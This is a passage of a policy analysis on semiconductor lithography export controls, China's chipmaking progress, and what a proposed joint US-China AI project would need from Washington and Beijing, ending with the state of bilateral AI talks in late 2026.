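A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and other machines then cut the pattern into the wafer or fill it with metal. The finest lines a machine can print in one exposure depend on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can gather. The physical limit is

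line width = wavelength ÷ (4 × NA)

The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that matter most here use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Immersion DUV machines put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35 and lets them print lines down to about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and, with an NA of 0.33, can print lines down to about 10 nm.

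The names of chip generations, such as "7 nm", no longer match the size of any part of the chip. The finest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. An EUV machine can print wires that fine in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot.

A factory without EUV gets around this by *multi-patterning*. In one version, it prints a row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, then etches the original lines away, leaving two fine lines of film for each original. But the extra steps take time and create more chances for defects. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

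Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. By 2024 all of the most advanced AI chips depended on EUV, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). ASML also makes nearly all the world's immersion lithography machines, which cost $60 million to $90 million each, and it can still sell some of them to China.

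### The other machines, and keeping them running

Between exposures, deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines cut into them, and inspection machines look for defects and misaligned layers. Multi-patterning requires more of each step. In 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* called lithography the primary choke point for China and these other machines secondary ones, and said that American and Japanese companies dominated the market.

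A lithography machine also needs a *track*, which coats each wafer with photoresist, bakes it and develops the pattern. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. So even if China built its own lithography machines, it could still depend on Japan to print wafers.

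The machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's engineers often do on site in China. A former ASML chief executive has said the company can service most machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls. Some Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

### What the United States restricts

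The Commerce Control List covers the most advanced machines in entries 3B001 and 3B002. It classifies immersion machines largely by *overlay*, meaning how accurately they align one exposure with the last, because multi-patterning fails if the exposures are misaligned.

Section 744.23, the rule on supplies to advanced Chinese factories, covers many of the machines the list leaves out. For processors, "advanced" means the 16/14 nm generation or better. The rules also affect China's own toolmakers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*, parts that will end up in Chinese-made chipmaking machines need a licence from their first export.

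A rule that depends on what a factory makes is hard to enforce when one machine can make several generations of chip. SMIC can buy a machine for 28 nm car chips and later use it for 7 nm processors.

Under section 744.6, US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at a factory in China. Support includes shipping and servicing machines. If SMIC hired an American engineer to repair a Dutch machine on its 7 nm line, she would need a licence even if the machine had no American parts. BIS exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States and most allied countries, because those companies have to follow export rules of their own.

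This restriction would not stop American technicians from installing servers at the data centre near Shanghai, since they would not be helping to make chips. It could, however, affect the own-chips form. An American researcher could probably tell Huawei that its chips kept crashing during a training run, as any customer might. If she then helped Huawei's engineers redesign the processor that SMIC makes for them, she might need a licence. The project could avoid the problem by keeping its American staff out of chip design.

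BIS also tightened the rules for foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, but lost it at the end of 2025. BIS had said it wanted the factories to keep running but not to expand or upgrade, and it gave the companies annual licences for 2026 instead. A joint project would not need any of these factories as suppliers.

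### The Dutch and Japanese rules

Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed with Washington in January 2023 to restrict some lithography machines, and both then introduced controls. The Dutch began with the best immersion machines and in September 2024 took over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In testimony to Congress, Ball (2025) said that the Netherlands still let certain Chinese companies buy the NXT:1980i for older types of chip, and that these companies stockpiled the machines or diverted them to advanced production. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, similarly objects that the restrictions on some advanced DUV machines apply only to named companies, so others in China can still buy them. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that "there is no leakage".

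BIS extended its rules to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, but exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further. It would restrict all immersion machines, including the servicing of those already in Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing licences.

The Senate version would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to the foreign machines. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the full extension would end in late August 2027.

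Supporters of the export control bill want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but by early December Congress had not decided whether to do so. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the export controls, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the export control bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

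A joint project could proceed under the sales ban because it needs no new machines. The servicing ban could matter if the project relied on Chinese factories for many years.

### How far China has got

SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022, all made without EUV. It makes a Huawei phone processor with a newer process called N+3, but AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield (share of chips that work) at 5 nm. The American Enterprise Institute reports yield estimates as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, at a cost 40–50% above TSMC's.

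For advanced chips made with older machines in general, Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. A simple formula helps to check this. If defects fall on the wafer at random, then

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density at 7 nm near 0.14 per square centimetre, about twice TSMC's on its 5 nm and 6 nm processes. A large AI processor might measure 6.5 square centimetres, so the yield would be e^(−0.91), or 40%. With half as many defects, it would be 63%. The 40% figure is therefore plausible for large AI processors, though smaller chips made on the same line would have much higher yields.

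China's factories have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, writes in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports.

Chinese toolmakers have grown fastest outside lithography. They supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and inspection, and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips and packaging. The broker Bernstein puts their overall share lower, at a little over a quarter in 2026.

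In July 2026 China began making its own immersion machines in small numbers. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the work, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It planned about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. The Chinese machine resembles an ASML model from around 2008. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* predicts that China would have to redesign the machine and work on it for several more years to make chips below 10 nm.

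Forecasts differ partly because they describe different achievements. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project asks when Chinese machines will make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale, and its estimates centre on 2035. In one of its calculations, ASML needed 8 to 11 years to get from a machine like China's 2025 prototype to 7 nm production, so China would get there between 2033 and 2036. That calculation is fragile because it relies on one company's history, and Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, some from having worked there.

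China is further from producing its own EUV machines. In early 2025 it completed a prototype that produces EUV light, but the machine had not made a working chip. Beijing's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the work call 2030 more realistic. UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within ten years, and the AI Futures Project expects commercial production in the late 2030s or later.

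### From an order to a finished chip

Suppose BIS and the Dutch government allowed the project to order one immersion machine for SMIC on 1 January 2027, so that SMIC could make chips for the site near Shanghai. The table is for a case in which ASML has a machine nearly ready and everything goes well.

| Stage | What happens | Assumed time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | ASML completes, tests and ships the machine | 6 months | July 2027 |
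| Installation | Engineers reassemble it and connect it to a track | 2 months | September 2027 |
| Qualification | SMIC prints test wafers and corrects the machine until its results match the rest of the line | 3 months | December 2027 |
| Wafer production | Wafers go through about 80 lithography steps, at a day and a half each with the work in between | 4 months | April 2028 |
| Packaging | A factory adds memory, tests the chips and builds servers | 2 months | June 2028 |

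The first chips from the new machine would be ready after 17 months. The example frontier run takes 100 days. If the project instead bought finished chips and needed six months to receive and install them, it could complete three such runs before then.

Real cases have taken longer when the machine or the process was new. ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine capable of 7 nm, in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018. ASML began shipping its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put it into commercial use in 2019, and 5 nm chips followed in 2020. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine in September 2025 and did not plan to use it on a production line before 2027.

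These cases are too pessimistic a comparison for a repeat order, because SMIC already knows how to run ASML's immersion machines. They are more relevant to EUV, which SMIC has never used in production. If an EUV machine reached Shanghai in July 2027 and SMIC matched TSMC's three years from first shipment to 5 nm chips, it would be making those chips in mid-2030. But TSMC had already worked closely with ASML for years before that first shipment.

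ASML may not have a machine to spare. It plans to increase its capacity to make immersion lithography machines by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, but other customers want those machines too. SMIC would wait even longer if it also needed a new building or more etching machines.

### A larger Chinese share or a longer project

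The best reason to want more machines would be that China had to contribute far more of its own chips. But the processors for even a large cluster take up little of SMIC's capacity. Suppose each Chinese chip contains two processors of 650 square millimetres and, as in Epoch AI's estimates, one package in five fails. For a site with 20,000 chips:

1. The packaging plant needs 20,000 ÷ 0.8 = 25,000 packages, which contain 50,000 processors.
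2. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 such processors. At a yield of 40%, 32 of them work.
3. SMIC has to process 50,000 ÷ 32 = about 1,560 wafers.

This is about one day's output for SMIC, which makes 45,000 advanced wafers a month by SemiAnalysis's figure. Making the 290,000 Chinese chips that could do the frontier run in 100 days would take about 22,700 wafers, or half a month's output. If the yield were only 20%, it would take a full month's output. The project would have to take this capacity from other customers, but it would not need a new lithography machine.

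Memory, the tighter limit, also depends on lithography. CXMT uses immersion machines and multi-patterning, so more machines could eventually help it grow. But it already expects to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron, and new machines alone would not raise its low yields in high-bandwidth memory. Importing memory would fill a temporary gap sooner than importing machines.

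A machine would also be much harder to confine to the project than a shipment of chips. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one ASML immersion machine can make up to 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. If the machine ran half the time and each wafer needed 40 passes, it could process 30,000 wafers. At the yields above, that is enough for about 384,000 finished chips, provided the factory had everything else it needed. The project could use 20,000 of them, and SMIC would still have a machine that works for many years. Inspectors would have to track the project's wafers through the factory, where they would look like all the others.

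OpenSeek would not need chipmaking machines to do its work. It would have no planned end, so the machines would have time to arrive, which removes the main objection to ordering them. But although OpenSeek would replace its chips several times over ten years, it could buy finished chips from a newer generation each time.

OpenSeek aims to deny either country a decisive advantage, but if China's half of the computing depended on deliveries of American chips, Washington could let that half fall behind by stopping them. Allowing factories in China to buy equipment without restriction would reduce this risk, which is the strongest argument for relaxing the control. But China would still rely on ASML for parts and maintenance for imported machines, and Washington could probably stop those too. Only machines made in China would remove the dependence, and China could develop them without American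 exports. OpenSeek could also stockpile chips in China, though the loss would be larger if the two countries fell out.

SMIC already has ASML machines, which ASML maintains. If the MATCH Act ended that maintenance, SMIC's output might fall within a year or two, and a Chinese contribution planned for 2030 could fall with it. A project that relied on SMIC's chips might need Congress not to ban this servicing, but it would not need today's rules relaxed. SMIC could make all the processors for the 20,000-chip site before its machines next needed servicing.

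### Selling chips while withholding machines

Some people who accept chip sales to China want to keep the equipment controls because they expect the combination to keep China dependent on imports. Brown compares how much control the United States keeps after each kind of deal. It can cut off rented computing at any time. It cannot recall chips it has sold, but it can refuse to sell more. It has very little influence over chips that China makes with its own machines. On this view, exporting a lithography machine gives up much more control than exporting chips, because the machine helps China do without later shipments.

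Brown's estimates suggest that withholding machines would make a large difference. Even if China used all its current immersion machines to make AI chips and solved its etching and deposition problems, he expects it to produce only about a tenth as much as the United States through 2035. If it kept importing machines at the 2024 and 2025 rate, it might approach or reach parity within about ten years. This upper scenario also assumes that American production levels off and China prioritizes AI chips.

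Critics reply that China will build its own industry whatever the United States sells or withholds, and that bans help it do so. Chinese factories long avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better. Controls give them a reason to accept worse ones, which lets Chinese toolmakers improve their machines by testing them on real production lines. The Hindustan Times article argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up, and adds that ASML's sales in China help pay for the research that keeps it ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to look for ways around the choke points instead of repeating every step ASML took. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that developers can also work around a shortage of chips with more efficient models.

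The critics are right that Beijing intends to rely less on foreign suppliers. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers, and Beijing has held back purchases of the H200 even though Washington allows them. American chip sales create little dependence if China buys few chips. They also take few customers from Huawei as long as it can sell nearly everything it makes.

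But controls can strengthen China's motive to replace foreign machines and still delay it in building good ones. China has wanted its own EUV machines since at least 2015, and seven years after the Dutch ban it has a prototype that makes no chips. In 2019 CSET judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, and so far that looks right. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* still calls lithography the "most stubborn bottleneck" in China's equipment industry.

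The policy is politically contentious in Europe because ASML loses sales while Nvidia may keep some of its own. The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis said of this difference that "it doesn't make any sense", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The difference makes sense if Washington cares most about who can make chips in the 2030s, but the Dutch are being asked to bear much of the cost. A joint project would strengthen the complaint if it sent 20,000 American chips to Shanghai while ASML's engineers could not go there.

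## Demands and refusals beyond what the project needs

A joint project could run without sending China any standalone memory chips or chipmaking machines, but China might refuse to join unless it got them. The United States might also refuse the few relaxations the project needs. In 2025 China asked the United States to relax its control on memory, but it has since agreed to talks on AI with the control still in force. China would also have to lift some of its own barriers before a project could start.

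### What Beijing has asked for

China's most specific known request was for the United States to ease its export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted this as part of a trade deal. The team of He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks, had already raised the subject in some of that year's negotiations. Huawei was relying on its stockpile of foreign memory at the time, so easing the control would have let it make more chips, but the United States did not agree to do so.

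Washington backed down on two other controls in 2025. In May it began requiring licences for chip-design software going to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after the two governments reached a deal on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In September it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. China replied with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures under a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Washington had introduced both controls only weeks before it gave them up, and the older controls on memory and machines stayed in place.

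Beijing's public demands in 2026 have been broader and vaguer. In June its Commerce Ministry urged the United States to "stop its discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Shortly before the September summit in Washington, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned that the United States might use AI talks to delay China's progress. Asked what assurances China wanted, he said only that the two sides had a long way to go, according to World Journal's *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists an AI incident channel and work on tariffs and military communications among the summit's results. The two governments announced no relief from the chip controls, whether or not Xi asked for it.

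China responded more sharply to the November rule on remote access. Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. China's account of the meeting included a call for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

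### Whether Beijing would join without memory and machines

Beijing would probably not accept a project that left China's factories short of memory and machines, because its AI developers would still depend on hardware that Washington could withhold. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". It would probably be as suspicious of a project that took China's best researchers and did nothing for its chip industry.

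Some Chinese experts see hardware supply as part of the US-China relationship. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 雙方為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li accepts that the two countries will compete, but argues that in healthy competition each side innovates rather than cutting off the other's supply chain. The controls on memory and machines are cutoffs of this kind.

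However, Beijing has kept negotiating while these controls stayed in force. It agreed to a regular AI dialogue in September, and a week after the November rule it extended a concession on minerals. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Relaxing the memory controls should also become less valuable to China as CXMT improves its own HBM.

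Soon after the September summit, Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, argued that cooperation does not require either country to hand over its technology. Choi reports in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that Liu wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risks. They would agree on how much autonomy makes a system dangerous, which model behaviours count as security incidents, and when developers should slow or stop training. Liu says they can do this without sharing core technology or model parameters, even if their technological rivalry gets worse.

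Liu is describing cooperation on risk, so his argument does not show that Beijing would join an AGI project on the same terms. Under those terms, neither country would share core technology, so China would not get OpenAI's training methods and the United States would not get DeepSeek's. Joint testing could work without that exchange, but OpenSeek could not. Liu does think American companies, whose best models are mostly closed, should take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks.

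A commentator in the Chinese business press, who does not speak for the government, accepts more of the controls. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, Zhang Rui (2026) would keep strict limits on military AI, advanced chip design and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, while expanding cooperation on safety and basic science. Joint research would go ahead project by project, with a review and rules on data and intellectual property. This is closer to a licence for one project than to a general opening.

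Beijing's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it would join a project, because talks require very little of it. It can discuss AI accidents, for example, without giving up any researchers. It would probably accept the access-only form, and perhaps a small joint site, without relaxed export controls on memory or machines. It is much less likely to merge a lab like DeepSeek into a joint project on those terms.

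A promise of no new controls might matter more to Beijing than the repeal of old ones. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, was likely to be "a pretty big red line for China". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in a syndicated article that NDTV carried that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington could make this promise without sending China any equipment. But Trump could not guarantee it, because Congress can pass new controls, and the Democrats who won both chambers in November want stricter ones.

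### What China would have to lift

Beijing's own rules could stop the data centre near Shanghai even if BIS licensed every chip. A US licence does not get a chip through Chinese customs, as with the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered those less than 30% complete to remove any foreign ones. A joint project would almost certainly have state funding, so Beijing would have to exempt it.

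Monitoring could be harder to agree on. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". The location check described for the Shanghai site depends on a similar feature, so Beijing would have to accept a feature at the joint site that it treats as a threat elsewhere. Beijing might be more willing to let inspectors count the chips by hand.

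China also requires its companies to get a licence before exporting any technology listed in a government catalogue. In August 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content based on a user's data, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Those entries are a poor fit for the training of language models, but Beijing can add others. From 29 December 2026 exporters will need a licence for certain walking robots, their key parts and related software, and controls on selected AI products are reportedly to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors. If those controls cover model weights or training code, a Chinese lab would need Beijing's permission to bring its own weights or code to a cluster in Japan.

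Chinese researchers might also need Beijing's permission to work abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Beijing might worry less about a site in Singapore than one in Virginia, but Chinese secrets could leak at either.

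China uses its mineral controls mainly to put pressure on Washington. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use, and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, antimony and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The general licensing requirement and the ban on supplying the US military remain, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

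A joint project would buy finished chips, so it would not need China to lift its mineral export controls. A full ban on those exports could eventually disrupt the companies that make the chips, but that would affect all their customers, not just the project.

| Chinese barrier | Form affected | What the project needs from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on importing and using Nvidia chips | Inside-China | Import approval and an exemption for one site |
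| Objection to chips that report their location | Inside-China | Acceptance of the checks, or of inspections in their place |
| Controls on exporting technology | Outside-China, own-chips, and inside-China if Chinese code leaves the country | A licence for any listed Chinese technology the project uses |
| Travel advice to researchers | Any form with Chinese staff abroad | Permission for named staff |
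| Mineral controls | None directly | Nothing |

Like BIS, Beijing could meet these needs with permission for one project and keep its general rules.

### The case for relaxing nothing

After the September summit, Trump rejected sharing AI technology with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He said the United States leads by at least a year, and perhaps by 18 months or more. CAISI estimates the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro at only eight months, but even a short lead supports his argument that the leader gives away more than it receives.

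Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the lead for a different reason. In an essay published on 12 September, he called for the industry to slow down enough to make its systems safer. He also wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because a lead gives them time to make their systems safer. If making a model safe delays it by four months, a country that leads by eight months will still be four months ahead, but a country that leads by two months will fall behind. Amodei believes a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

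Amodei has long supported chip controls as a way to keep that lead. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting advantage. By that measure, licensing 20,000 H200s would do little damage unless it led to licences for many more, while sharing the best weights or training methods would do far more harm.

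Belfield argues that a joint US-Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes a project limited to the United States and its allies. Access to advanced chips would be a main incentive to take part, since only countries whose regulation passed international inspection could import them. Giving China the chips through a joint project would weaken that incentive.

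Security is another obstacle. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A company needs the fifth level to stop the most capable governments. A joint project would bring in people whom Beijing could pressure, before its operators could reliably stop an insider.

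Belfield objects to building AGI with China, but his plan does not exclude China permanently. It would let a country earn chips by regulating AI well, and the last phase of the allied project consists of agreements with adversaries. He therefore does not object to every future relaxation of the chip controls.

### Replies to the case for relaxing nothing

Amodei's argument works only if the leading country uses its lead to slow down. On the day Trump refused to open up American AI, he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If American companies keep racing however large their lead is, holding China further back gives no extra time for safety. Amodei could answer that a later president may choose differently, and that a lead can't be recovered once it is given away.

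A second reply is that China can get around the controls. The Straits Times reported that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Together, these would have made up about 40% of China's advanced computing. Zhang adds that researchers publish their methods, anyone can download an open model, and distillation makes some abilities cheaper to copy.

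But by the same figures, if Washington stopped all the renting and smuggling, China would have about 60% of the computing it would otherwise have had. A training run that would have taken 100 days using all of China's computing would then take about 167. The renting and smuggling are therefore as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to relax them. They do weaken the claim that a small, monitored joint site would give China something it could not get elsewhere.

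Another common reply is that controls speed up China's own industry. *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that analysts expect Chinese companies and their government to keep investing heavily in domestic chips after the November rule. They would probably do so anyway, and one licence for a joint site would be too small to change that.

The most serious reply is that if the United States builds AGI only with its allies, China has strong reason to keep racing to build its own. CBS News reports that Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls this race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear that the other will.

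Suppose each country scores 4 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 if it alone holds back. Racing earns a country one point more than holding back, whatever the other country does. So both race and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had held back.

A monitored joint project could change this by making a secret race risky. Suppose a country that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 2 if the other side finds out and starts racing too. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth

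4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

on average. That is less than 3, the value of holding back, if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

The result depends heavily on how much each government thinks winning alone is worth. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p*, and inspectors need a better than 87.5% chance of discovering it. If both governments think this way, a joint project would need very good monitoring.

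This reply supports a narrow relaxation better than a general one. The more unmonitored chips a country has, the easier it is to race in secret. If BIS licensed a joint site but kept its controls on other chip sales, China would have fewer chips for a secret project. The United States would still have plenty, so Beijing would want to inspect American data centres too. Without those inspections, the project would limit China's ability to cheat much more than America's.

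### The talks up to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed in 2023 to start a dialogue on AI and held one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The dialogue then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive it.

According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said that, besides incident warnings and model testing, future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The two governments can discuss all of this without relaxing any export control.

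Even a channel for sharing AI incident reports is hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said in early October that he understood the channel was already working. But after the Shenzhen summit in November, The Straits Times reported that its scope and operation were still unclear.

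The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave that date on the 24th. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had become less likely since allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. She said Chinese officials could see the divisions in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 approvals, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

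Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trade, AI regulation and Taiwan are reportedly on the agenda, and a tariff deal is possible, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*. The trade truce and China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress takes office.
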